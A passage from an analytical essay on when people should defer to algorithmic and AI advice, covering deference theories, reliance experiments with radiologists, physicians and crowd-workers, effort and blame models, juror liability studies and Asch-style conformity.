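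He concludes that a layperson may reject outrageous advice only for reasons from outside the expert's field, such as disagreement from other experts or logical errors that the layperson can detect. It is not enough that the advice seems absurd, because true claims can seem absurd to people without the relevant training. Suppose someone ties a rope tightly around the equator and then lengthens it by 12 metres. Most people expect almost no gap between the rope and the ground, but the gap would be 1.9 metres all the way round.

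The worker doesn't seem to need any of this to reject "bus". She has looked at the picture, and people who look at such pictures are nearly always right. A preemptionist can agree by denying that the algorithm is an authority for her. Jäger's definition requires an authority to be in a substantially better position than the person, and an algorithm that is right 95% of the time isn't in a better position than someone who is right 99% of the time.

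But this depends on how one defines the task. Suppose many of the pictures are blurred, and the worker is right on 90% of the whole batch and 99% of the clear pictures, while the algorithm is right on 95% of clear and blurred ones alike. The algorithm is then more accurate on the whole batch, but she is more accurate on the clear pictures. Under preemption, whether she should defer to the algorithm about the bicycle therefore depends on whether the domain is all photographs or only clear ones.

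Grundmann defines expertise partly by method. An astronomer predicts the return of a comet far better than a layperson does, but is no better at seeing that it has returned. On this definition, the bicycle is like the visible comet, and the worker can trust her eyes. Jäger objects that an earlier version of this reply, by Constantin and Grundmann, would deny the astronomer authority even when the layperson looks up and finds that the prediction was correct. Bayes' rule avoids the problem because it can be applied without deciding who the authority is. It requires only the worker's and the algorithm's accuracy on pictures like this one, although someone still has to decide which pictures are alike.

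### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

Lange applies the debate to AI and sides with the total-evidence view. He thinks the standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI than for human experts. Users may assume from a system's good record that it has already taken their own reasons into account. And when a system gives an answer without reasons, a doctor who gives up her own reasoning to follow it has no other reasoning to rely on.

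His rule is that a user should defer to an AI system with a well-established advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

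The last condition covers an officer who learned this morning that the applicant's employer has closed. The formula has no field for this, so his evidence adds to what it counts. Another officer might feel uneasy about an applicant's low savings. The formula already counts savings, so his unease is probably not a good reason to withhold deference.

Lange presents the system's output as a reason to weigh alongside one's own, but his rule is closer to all-or-nothing. If none of the conditions holds, the user defers, and the rule doesn't specify how much the user's own doubts should lower their confidence. This is very close to the position of Grundmann, who also exempts evidence that the expert lacks and lets laypeople take account of disagreement among experts. In practice, the two views differ more over whether people can be trusted to recognise the exceptions than over which exceptions exist.

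Preemptionists have a good argument against letting the officer override the formula whenever he believes he knows something it doesn't. Suppose he does this on 20 files. On 4 of them he really does know something, and he is right on 3. On the other 16 he has only a strong impression, and he is right on 4. He gets 7 of the 20 right, whereas following the formula would have given him 13. If he had overridden it only on the first 4, he would have gained 2 files. Overriding improves his accuracy only if he is right on more than half the files he overrides. Grove and Meehl's studies give little reason to expect that, since the clinicians in them usually had extra information and still rarely beat the formula.

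This is a reason to limit the exceptions, though, not to abolish them. A bank can usually check which facts its formula uses. It could let officers override the formula only when they can name a fact it leaves out, and then count how often they are right. It is harder to know what went into a language model's answer. Lange suggests that the user can give the system the new reason and ask for an updated assessment. That is sensible, provided the system doesn't change its answer whenever someone objects.

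Lange adds that few current systems will easily meet his standard for an authority, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. Narrow medical-imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation.

### How well people weigh advice

People sometimes give their own evidence too much weight and sometimes too little. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Their expertise probably gave them better evidence than laypeople had, but they overestimated the difference.

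Radiologists have shown a similar tendency. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't use. The history improved their assessments. The AI's predictions didn't improve them on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

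Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' stated probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. In the loan example, this second error is like using the first row of the table when the true situation is closer to the second. It makes a person too slow to give way when the AI disagrees and too confident when it agrees. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it would usually be better to assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

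Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found the opposite error. In a game played for real money, merely knowing that advice came from an AI made people over-rely on it. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, which often left them, and sometimes third parties, worse off.

*Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023) outlines a planned experiment of this kind. A player either keeps a sum of money or hands all of it to a partner, which triples it. The partner then keeps everything or gives half back. A player who hands the money over gets back either one and a half times the stake or nothing, and so gains on average only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to share. In one round, the player gets advice based on the new partner's past decisions, labeled as coming from either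 an expert or an AI.

The plan was to treat following counterintuitive advice as a sign of overtrust, since players get this advice only once and have no experience showing that it beats their own judgement. This is a fair way to grade players' strategy, up to a point. If players can see the partner's past decisions themselves, the advice adds no new facts and can only be better than their own judgement if the AI interprets those decisions better. There is little to interpret when a partner has nearly always kept the money, but with a more mixed record, a player might reasonably suspect that the AI had noticed a pattern. Following the advice is therefore the best evidence of over-reliance when the advice is most counterintuitive.

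Trials with doctors show that the weight a person's own evidence should keep depends heavily on the quality of the advice. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through written cases with either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4, a language model. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others but no better than GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that their own knowledge had improved on its answers.

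*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians trained in the use of AI, with errors planted in the language model's advice to some of them. Those who saw wrong recommendations on three of six cases scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, against about 85% for those whose advice contained no planted errors. Wrong advice therefore made even trained physicians less accurate. But the trial doesn't show that they gave the advice more weight than it deserved. A model that is usually right may deserve a great deal of weight, and the comparison group had good advice rather than none.

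The difficulty of the decision also seems to matter. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* found that people relied appropriately on AI when decisions took little mental effort but tended to over-rely on it when they took a lot. Because the study judged reliance by the outcome, some of the extra over-reliance may have been reasonable, as it was for people counting the larger crowds.

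### Deciding before seeing the advice

One popular remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the algorithm's. The officer would then have to form an opinion and notice when the formula contradicts it. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that this reduced over-reliance.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found no such benefit. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was wrong about 4 of the 15. About half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, while the others made their own first and could change it after seeing the AI's.

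In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants who decided before seeing the AI's advice accepted its wrong answers more often. The reported coefficient corresponds to odds about 58% higher. The researchers suggest that people who had already spent time on a choice were more open to the advice. The stakes were imaginary, so the result may not carry over to real decisions, but it counts against the idea that writing down an answer is enough to make people defend it.

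Deciding first did not necessarily make participants weigh the advice badly. Their initial answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI's predictions, and they switched in 35% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Final accuracy across the whole experiment was 73%. If those who decided first also finished near that figure, switching raised their accuracy by about 6 points, while switching in a random third of disagreements would have raised it by only about 2. In that case, they must have had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong, even though they accepted more wrong answers.

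### Testing whether the person knows something the algorithm doesn't

Whether the officer's opinion deserves any weight is partly a factual question that an employer can test. Comparing his accuracy with the formula's is not an adequate test, because he could be right less often overall and still notice things in interviews that no formula could find in the file.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a direct test for this extra information. The tester pairs cases that look the same, or nearly the same, in the data available to an algorithm, then decides at random whether to swap the expert's two predictions in each pair. If the expert knows nothing relevant beyond the data, the swaps shouldn't systematically make the predictions worse, because nothing he knows distinguishes the two cases. The tester repeats this many times and checks how often the shuffled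 predictions do as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, the expert probably has information that the data leave out.

Suppose the bank finds ten pairs of applicants with matching files. In each pair, one applicant repaid and the other defaulted, and the officer had predicted one of each. With no information beyond the files, he would match the right prediction to the right applicant in about half of the pairs. If he gets nine of the ten right, the chance of doing at least that well by luck is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. The bank should conclude that he knows something relevant that isn't in the files, even if the formula has a better record than he does across all files.

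Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors' decisions reflected information that a standard screening score didn't include, although the score was arguably more accurate than they were. A hospital is therefore unlikely to get the best decisions by replacing the doctors with the score or by letting them ignore it.

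A negative result is harder to interpret. The officer may have no private information, or there may be too few matching pairs to detect it. The bank also needs to know what happened to both applicants in each pair, but it can't if he refused one of them a loan. And if the pairs match only roughly, he may seem to have private information when he is responding to small differences that the formula could have used.

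Even a clear positive result applies only to his predictions as a whole. It shows that his opinion can improve on the information in the file, but he or the bank still has to work out how much weight to give it and for which applicants. One way is to fit a new formula to past outcomes, with his prediction as an input alongside the facts in the file. The fitting would set the weight on his prediction, so he could contribute what he knows without having to judge how it compares with the information in the file.

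## Following the algorithm to save effort or avoid blame

People can have good reasons to follow an algorithm that they expect to be less accurate than they are. Working out an answer takes time and attention, and people may be criticized more for a mistake they make alone than for the same mistake made on an algorithm's advice. These reasons have no bearing on which answer is correct, but either can make following the algorithm the best choice for them, even when its advice adds no useful information.

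### How effort changes the threshold

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Joshua Holstein and colleagues model someone who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. A right answer earns a reward γ and a wrong one costs a penalty β. Solving also takes effort worth λ, whatever the result. If P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, the expected values are:

accept: P(AI)γ − (1 − P(AI))β

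solve: P(H)γ − (1 − P(H))β − λ

Setting the first to be at least as large as the second, cancelling β and dividing by γ + β gives the rule for accepting:

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is the effort as a fraction of what is at stake. Suppose the worker earns 6p for a right label and nothing for a wrong one, is right 90% of the time and would pay 1p to avoid the effort of labelling a picture. Her threshold is 90% minus one-sixth, or about 73%. If the AI is right 75% of the time, accepting its label earns her 4.5p on average, slightly more than the 4.4p she gets from labelling the picture herself (5.4p minus 1p of effort). If a right label earned £1, her threshold would be 89%, and she would do much better by labelling the picture herself.

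If "do better" in the strategy-graded standard refers only to accuracy, she relies on the algorithm too much when she accepts the less accurate answer for 6p. If it also takes her effort into account, she relies on the algorithm the right amount.

Naming the object in a clear photograph takes almost no effort, so saving effort seems a poor excuse for labelling a bicycle as a bus. If she values that effort at a tenth of a penny and is right 99% of the time, her threshold for following the algorithm is above 97% even when only 6p is at stake. But she can't tell that a picture is easy without looking at it. If many of the pictures are blurred, and the algorithm is more accurate than she is on the whole batch, she might reasonably accept every suggestion without looking, and so click "bus" without noticing the bicycle.

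In that case she never made a judgement of her own, so she had none to overrule. Someone who sees only her final label can't tell this apart from conformity. Experiments that ask for an answer before showing the advice rule out this possibility, but they also make participants do most of the work before they see it, so they may underestimate how often people follow algorithms to save effort.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

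Holstein and colleagues tested whether payment changes how much people rely on an AI. They gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. In earlier data, people and the AI were about equally good on ten of the images, the AI was better on ten, and people were better on ten. Participants saw the AI's label and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept the label or go to another screen and choose one themselves.

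There were 60 people in each of three groups. All three payment schemes had the same maximum of £1.80.

| Payment scheme | Pay for a right answer | Bonus for solving alone and being right | AI's label accepted | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | None | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, only where the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

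Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance, by 1.59 standard deviations for the fixed bonus and 1.34 for the targeted one. Accuracy hardly changed, falling by 0.10 standard deviations with the fixed bonus and rising by 0.09 with the targeted one. The paper reports these differences in accuracy as highly significant, but with 60 people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Holstein and colleagues put the most stress on the images where people were better than the AI. Accuracy on those images was 57.3% with the targeted bonus and 49.9% with standard pay. That difference, a quarter of a standard deviation, could also be due to chance, though this is less clear.

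Participants on standard pay were already fairly selective. They accepted the AI's label 73% of the time on images where the AI was better, but only 22% of the time on images where people were better.

A bonus of θ for solving a problem alone and getting it right changes the threshold to:

P(AI) ≥ P(H) + (θP(H) − λ)/(γ + β)

The bonus θ exactly offsets the effort λ when θ = λ/P(H), where P(H) is the person's chance of being right. For someone who is right half the time and values the effort at 1p, the offsetting bonus is 2p. With the experiment's fixed bonus of 3p, this person's threshold for accepting advice would be 67% accuracy, so they would reject advice that was right 60% of the time in favour of their own less accurate judgement. Participants with the fixed bonus did reject a lot of good advice, accepting the AI's label on only 30% of the images where it was better.

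Some participants chose to solve the image themselves but then entered the AI's label to collect the bonus. The rate of matching answers was 45% with the fixed bonus, 32% with the targeted one and 17% with standard pay. Some of the participants whose answers matched must have agreed with the AI, but several said they had entered its label for the money.

The experiment shows that pay affects how much people rely on the AI. It is weaker evidence that people had been relying on the AI to save effort, because a bonus would also tempt someone who had followed it for its accuracy. The researchers had assumed that solving an image would take 20 seconds, which allows only 15 images in five minutes. People with the fixed bonus chose to solve most of their images and still completed about 27, so solving an image probably took less effort than the researchers had planned.

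Whether the targeted bonus improved performance depends on what the employer wants. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 17 correct answers per person with the fixed bonus, 16 with standard pay and 15 with the targeted bonus. Participants with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load. An employer who needs many labels quickly would have little reason to adopt the targeted bonus.

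### When advice is worth checking

Instead of accepting the advice or starting from scratch, a person can look over the algorithm's answer and correct any mistake they find. This is worth doing when:

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the advice is right, *d* is the chance that the check finds and corrects an error if there is one, *L* is the loss from an uncorrected error and *c* is the cost of checking. The table applies this to a clear photograph and a loan forecast, with a £1 loss for each.

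| | Clear photograph | Loan forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the advice is right (*p*) | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Chance that a check corrects an error (*d*) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Loss from an error (*L*) | £1 | £1 |
| Expected gain from checking | 5p | 3p |
| Cost of checking (*c*) | 1p | 5p |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No |

The photograph's label is worth checking because a glance at the photograph will reveal any mistake. The loan forecast is six times as likely to be wrong, but rereading the file usually won't tell the officer whether it is, so checking it isn't worthwhile. The worker who checks the labels should keep doing so unless the algorithm is right more than 99% of the time.

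The officer's result depends heavily on the loss being small. If a default would cost the bank £1,000, even his poor check has an expected gain of £30, so its 5p cost hardly excuses skipping it. For a real loan, the effort of checking excuses him only if the check is very expensive or almost useless.

The rule also assumes that checking never does harm. Suppose the officer wrongly overturns 5% of the forecasts that were right. That costs 0.7 × 0.05 × £1, or 3.5p per file, more than the 3p he gains by correcting errors, so he would do better not to check even if checking were free.

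Under this rule, a useful explanation of the algorithm's answer raises *d* or lowers *c*. Fok and Weld argue that explanations rarely help unless they let people check the answer. They list 29 results from published experiments in which people received advice with explanations. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when people saw only the AI's advice and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, when the results were already public.

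Explanations of the same type can differ greatly in how much they help. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds. But when an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check whether the reviewer liked the film overall.

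An incomplete explanation can also help. In the maze example, Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of a path would still save people enough work to be useful. But if the question is which of three exits is closest, they expect that showing a path to one exit would help little, because people would still have to find the shortest paths to the other two. They did not test these predictions.

No explanation can raise *d* to 1 for a loan forecast, because the officer can check the applicant's stated income against a payslip but can't check whether she will lose her job next spring.

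Checking is therefore another reason, besides their accuracy, to treat the officer and the worker differently. Even a worker who rightly believes that the algorithm is more accurate than she is on the whole batch should look at the picture if a glance costs 1p and saves an average of 5p. If she clicks "bus" without looking, she makes the mistake of skipping a cheap check that would settle the question.

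### How much checking is enough

People who work with automation sometimes miss its faults, and researchers often attribute this to complacency. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed fault is not enough to show complacency. An operator is complacent only if they monitor the system less than they should, so a researcher has to work out the best rate of monitoring before calling anyone complacent.

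Suppose the officer has 100 forecasts and time to check 20, and checking a wrong forecast reveals the error half the time. The formula's confidence is calibrated, at 90% for 80 of the forecasts and 60% for the other 20, so he can expect 8 errors in each group. If he checks the 20 doubtful forecasts, he can expect to catch 4 errors and miss 12. If he checked 20 of the confident ones instead, he could expect to catch only one. Checking the doubtful forecasts is therefore a good use of his time, even though he misses most of the errors.

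He should still check a few of the confident forecasts. The rule for checking counts only the loss on the file at hand, but a check can also reveal that the formula has become less reliable, which could prevent losses on hundreds of later files. The rule also leaves out any skill he might lose by rarely making forecasts himself.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI tool to look for bleeding in the brain. Only four agreed that they tended to examine a scan less thoroughly when the AI had labelled it negative. The true number could be higher, since people may not notice or admit this. But Moray and Inagaki's argument implies that looking somewhat less closely after a reliable all-clear isn't necessarily complacent, especially if the radiologist spends the time saved on more doubtful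 scans.

### The extra cost of being wrong alone

More of those radiologists worried about blame. Of the 65, 21 said they were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI.

Suppose a person suffers an extra penalty *b* for a mistake made without the algorithm, such as a reprimand from a manager. This lowers the expected value of solving the problem alone by (1 − P(H))*b*, so the rule for accepting becomes:

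P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ/(γ + β) − (1 − P(H))*b*/(γ + β)

If the worker who earns 6p per correct answer and is right 90% of the time also loses 6p for each of her own mistakes, her threshold for following the algorithm falls from 73% to 63%.

Effort matters less as the stakes rise, but blame often rises with them. A doctor may face a far worse penalty over a patient's death than over a rash. The effect of blame also depends on how likely the person is to be wrong. A penalty equal to the stakes lowers the threshold by one percentage point for someone who is right 99% of the time, but by 35 points for someone who is right 65% of the time. So the loan officer has much more to fear from this kind of blame than the worker does.

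Her accuracy gives her no protection, however, if the platform punishes disagreement itself. Nor does it help if she simply feels uncomfortable about disagreeing.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse how decisions change when people suffer an extra loss for mistakes they make by going against a recommendation. Suppose refusing a good borrower costs a bank £100 in lost profit, and a default costs it £400. The bank does best by lending whenever the chance of default is at most 100/(100 + 400), or 20%. If the algorithm recommends refusal, and the loan officer expects trouble as bad for him as losing £500 if he lends anyway and the applicant defaults, he will lend only when the chance is at most 100/(100 + 400 + 500), or 10%.

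If an applicant has a 15% chance of default, the bank would gain £25 on average by lending to her, since 0.85 × £100 − 0.15 × £400 = £25. Once the officer includes the £500 he would lose himself if she defaulted, the average becomes a loss of £50. He therefore refuses, which is the wrong decision for the bank even if he is right about her risk.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as this extra loss grows, people follow recommendations at least as often as before, and the employer's expected losses never fall. The effect is generally larger when decisions are noisy, because even a good decision has a substantial chance of turning out badly. A person who is certain of the answer has no reason to fear the extra loss, because they don't expect to make a mistake.

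They also show that a recommendation can be worse than none. Suppose half of all applicants default, both kinds of mistake cost the bank the same, and the officer is right 65% of the time whether he predicts default or repayment. The bank then buys a useless formula that recommends refusing half of the applicants at random. The officer knows it is useless, but if he lends against its advice and the applicant defaults, he expects the blame to hurt him as much as the mistake itself. He will therefore lend against the advice only if the chance of default is at most one-third. Even the applicants he thinks will repay have a 35% chance of defaulting, so he refuses everyone the formula advises him to refuse. He is right about half of those applicants and 65% of the others, so his overall accuracy falls from 65% to 57.5%.

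People are often penalized less for being too cautious than for not being cautious enough. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have to answer to an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. A judge who jails a harmless defendant may escape criticism because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. Fear of blame should therefore make people follow cautious advice more readily than bold advice, so it may explain only part of their reliance on algorithms.

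### Why the same mistake looks better in company

Blame can also arise when nobody sets out to punish disagreement. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled managers who make investment decisions one after another. Observers don't know which managers are able. Able managers tend to receive the same information, which is sometimes misleading, while poor managers act on noise. A manager who makes the same mistake as another may therefore just have been unlucky, but one who makes it alone looks incompetent. Managers may therefore ignore their own information and copy an earlier decision to protect their reputation.

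The same thing can happen with a formula in place of the earlier manager. Suppose the formula is right on 80% of files. A good officer, judging independently, agrees with it on 95% of the files it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, because the same surprising applicants mislead them both. A poor officer agrees with it half the time in either case. The bank initially thinks its officer is equally likely to be good or poor, and updates by Bayes' rule when it learns the outcome of one file.

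| What the bank sees | Chance that the officer is good |
|---|---|
| He and the formula are both right | 66% |
| He and the formula are both wrong | 55% |
| He is right and the formula is wrong | 44% |
| He is wrong and the formula is right | 9% |

In this example, the officer's reputation is better if he agrees with the formula and is wrong than if he disagrees and is right. If he cares only about his reputation, he should always agree with the formula. But a good officer who gave his own opinion would be right on 84% of files, so the bank loses some accuracy if he hides his disagreement.

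The result depends on good officers making the same mistakes as the formula. If they agreed with it on only 30% of the files it gets wrong, the chance that an officer is good would rise to 58% if he was right when the formula was wrong, and fall to 38% if both were wrong. An officer who was sure enough of his opinion would then gain by disagreeing. Scharfstein and Stein's result similarly requires able managers' errors to be correlated.

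### How jurors judge doctors who follow AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether potential jurors treat doctors more leniently for following an AI. American adults each read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less liability. The analysis included 1,356 people after exclusions, mostly for failed comprehension checks.

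The table arranges the average ratings by the dose that the doctor gave.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Doctors were rated 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave, for standard and nonstandard doses alike. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. In this experiment, following the AI therefore protected a doctor more than following ordinary practice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, accepting its advice raised the rating by 1.14 standard deviations compared with rejecting it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the doctor had to go against either the AI or ordinary practice, and accepting the advice raised the rating by only 0.31 standard deviations.

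These ratings resemble the extra loss in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, because the participants knew the outcome. As Tobia and colleagues describe it, the AI advice that doctors rejected was correct for the patient. The experiment therefore doesn't show how jurors would judge a doctor who overrode the AI and was right, but such a doctor is unlikely to be in court.

The protection was weaker in a more recent replication. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analyzed responses to the same story from 1,202 American laypeople. Following the AI's advice improved the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, about a third of the earlier figure, and giving the standard dose improved it by 0.29 points. The order of the four ratings stayed the same.

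Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. The physicians gave an average rating of 6.03 for accepting standard advice and 5.31 for rejecting it, so they seem to share the jurors' tendency. Among 1,358 German laypeople, however, the AI's backing made almost no difference to how they rated a doctor who had given the nonstandard dose (4.80 and 4.73).

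Other mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and agreeing with an AI protected the radiologist only slightly. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), just over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, and 50% did when an AI had also missed the bleed. They judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found it.

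Medicine@Brown (2025) reports that telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong also affected their verdicts. When the AI had missed the bleed too, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from half to one-third. This response can be reasonable, because if the AI rarely misses a bleed, a miss suggests that the bleed was hard to see.

Jurors may also reward visible effort. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports on a later experiment about radiologists' use of AI, in which 75% of mock jurors found fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, and 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. A second look might therefore be worthwhile for the radiologist even if it rarely finds anything, because it makes them easier to defend. The hospital might benefit more if the radiologist spent that time on another patient.

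All these experiments asked people to judge short descriptions. Real jurors hear experts on both sides and deliberate, and most malpractice cases never reach a jury. But doctors respond to the verdict they expect, so even a mistaken belief about juries can change how they use an AI.

### What is good for the person and what is good for others

When the worker saves effort, the platform may save money too. Suppose a correct label is worth £1 to the platform and her time costs it 1p per picture. If she is right 90% of the time, the platform wants her to accept the AI's label whenever the AI is at least 89% accurate. She is paid 6p for a correct label, so she does best by accepting the AI's label whenever it is at least 73% accurate. Their interests differ only when the AI's accuracy is between those two figures, and the platform could change what she does in those cases by paying her more for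 accuracy. People who depend on the labels but don't pay for her time would want her to decide for herself whenever she is more accurate than the AI.

Saving effort can therefore justify following an algorithm for the employer as well as the worker, as long as the employer also benefits from the saving. Avoiding blame is harder to justify to anyone but the worker. If the officer refuses the applicant with a 15% chance of default, she loses her loan, the bank loses £25 on average, and the officer gains only protection from a reprimand. That protection gives him a reason to refuse the loan, but it shouldn't change his mind about whether she would repay it.

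The conflict is more serious in medicine. Tobia and colleagues consider a doctor who is extremely confident that an AI's standard advice will harm a patient. Accepting the advice would give the doctor some legal protection, but they say a sufficiently high chance of harm should outweigh that protection. The doctor's wish to avoid a lawsuit is understandable, but the patient has no reason to accept it as a justification.

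Blame can still be useful to an employer whose staff override good advice too often. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, people judge the probabilities correctly, so any extra penalty can only distort their decisions, but real people are often overconfident. Suppose that wrongly overriding the formula and wrongly following it cost the bank the same amount, and that when the officer feels two-thirds sure the formula is wrong, he is right only half the time. Without a penalty, he will override it whenever he feels more than 50% sure, and many of those overrides will be mistakes. A penalty for mistaken overrides, equal to the cost of the mistake, would make him wait until he felt at least two-thirds sure, the point above which his overrides are right more often than wrong. But the right penalty depends on how overconfident he is, and a bank that overestimates this will deter him from overriding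 the formula even when he has information it lacks.

A bank that wants the officer's honest opinion can judge his overrides by the reasons he had at the time, and hold him equally responsible for mistakes he makes by following the formula. It could also change the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should recommend the cautious option less often if people are afraid to reject that recommendation, or give a neutral "don't know" when it is least certain. They show that, if a neutral answer brings no extra blame, a designer can always choose recommendations that let the person do at least as well on average as either the person or the algorithm alone. With a neutral answer, the officer can use what he learned in the interview without going against a recommendation.

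## Why people follow visibly wrong answers on objective tasks

Saving effort and avoiding blame seem poor explanations of why the worker would click "bus" when the picture plainly shows a bicycle. Yet psychologists have seen people give wrong answers like this since the 1950s, first in agreement with other people and more recently with algorithms.

### One person against a unanimous group

In Asch's line-matching experiments, one real participant sat with six to eight confederates, and everyone answered aloud. The participant answered second to last, after hearing nearly the whole group. On the critical trials, the confederates all named the same wrong line.

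People rarely misjudged the lines in Asch's experiment when alone. But *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that his 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the critical trials, in which the rest of the group answered incorrectly. About three-quarters of participants went along with the group at least once, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*. These figures imply that those who went along at all did so on about half of the critical trials on average.

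Asch also asked participants to explain their answers. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he described some who quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right, and others who went along because they didn't want to spoil his results. Many suspected that the rest of the group were copying the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway. Some thought the disagreement showed a defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Those who went along underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason for caution about explanations people give afterwards.

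The participants who decided that the group was right may have reasoned well. Suppose a participant judges such lines correctly 99% of the time and believes that the others are just as accurate, honest and independent of one another. If there are two possible answers, one person who disagrees with him should leave him undecided, and two should make him 99% sure that he is wrong. Asch's participants faced at least six people who disagreed with them. Asch designed the experiment to make them believe that the others were reporting what they saw, and if they made a mistake, it was to believe this.

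An algorithm's disagreement gives the worker much less reason to doubt what she sees. The algorithm is only one adviser, however many pictures it has processed. Based on the earlier figures for a plain photograph, it has a 16% chance of being right when it contradicts her.

Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's experiment in 2021 with 210 people recruited at the University of Bern. Five confederates gave wrong answers on six of ten sets of lines. Participants who received only a flat fee followed them 33% of the time, close to Asch's figure. The rate varied from 10% to 47% across sets, and some sets had lines much closer in length than others, so part of the conformity may have come from real doubt about the right answer. Participants made almost no errors on the other four sets, but the confederates answered those correctly, so those results don't show how well people would have judged the harder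 sets alone.

A second group earned an extra Swiss franc for each right answer and followed the confederates 25% of the time. The payment therefore reduced conformity without eliminating it, though a franc is a small reward for contradicting a group.

The effect of paying people for accuracy may depend on how hard the task is. Franzen and Mader summarise an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people answered eyewitness questions alongside two confederates who agreed on wrong answers. The chance of a $20 prize for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. We would expect this if people who can't see the answer use others' answers as evidence, while those who can see it go along partly because they lose nothing by answering wrongly. But there were only about 22 people in each combination of difficulty and pay,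 and other experiments on pay have given conflicting results.

The Bern participants also answered yes or no to five political questions after hearing the group's answers. On average, the share who said yes was 38 percentage points higher when the group had said yes than when it had said no. This is the gap between groups pushing in opposite directions, so each group may have moved people by only about half that much. The figure therefore isn't directly comparable to the 33% for lines, though Franzen and Mader find the two strikingly close.

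### Workers who follow a wrong label

Liel and Zalmanson used a supposed AI instead of the roomful of people. It gave crowd-workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrong labels for images they could classify perfectly on their own.

Liel and Zalmanson's *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023) reported three studies with 1,085 workers, who followed wrong recommendations on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. Their 2025 paper covers four studies and 1,445 workers. The two samples may overlap, so adding the totals could count some workers twice.

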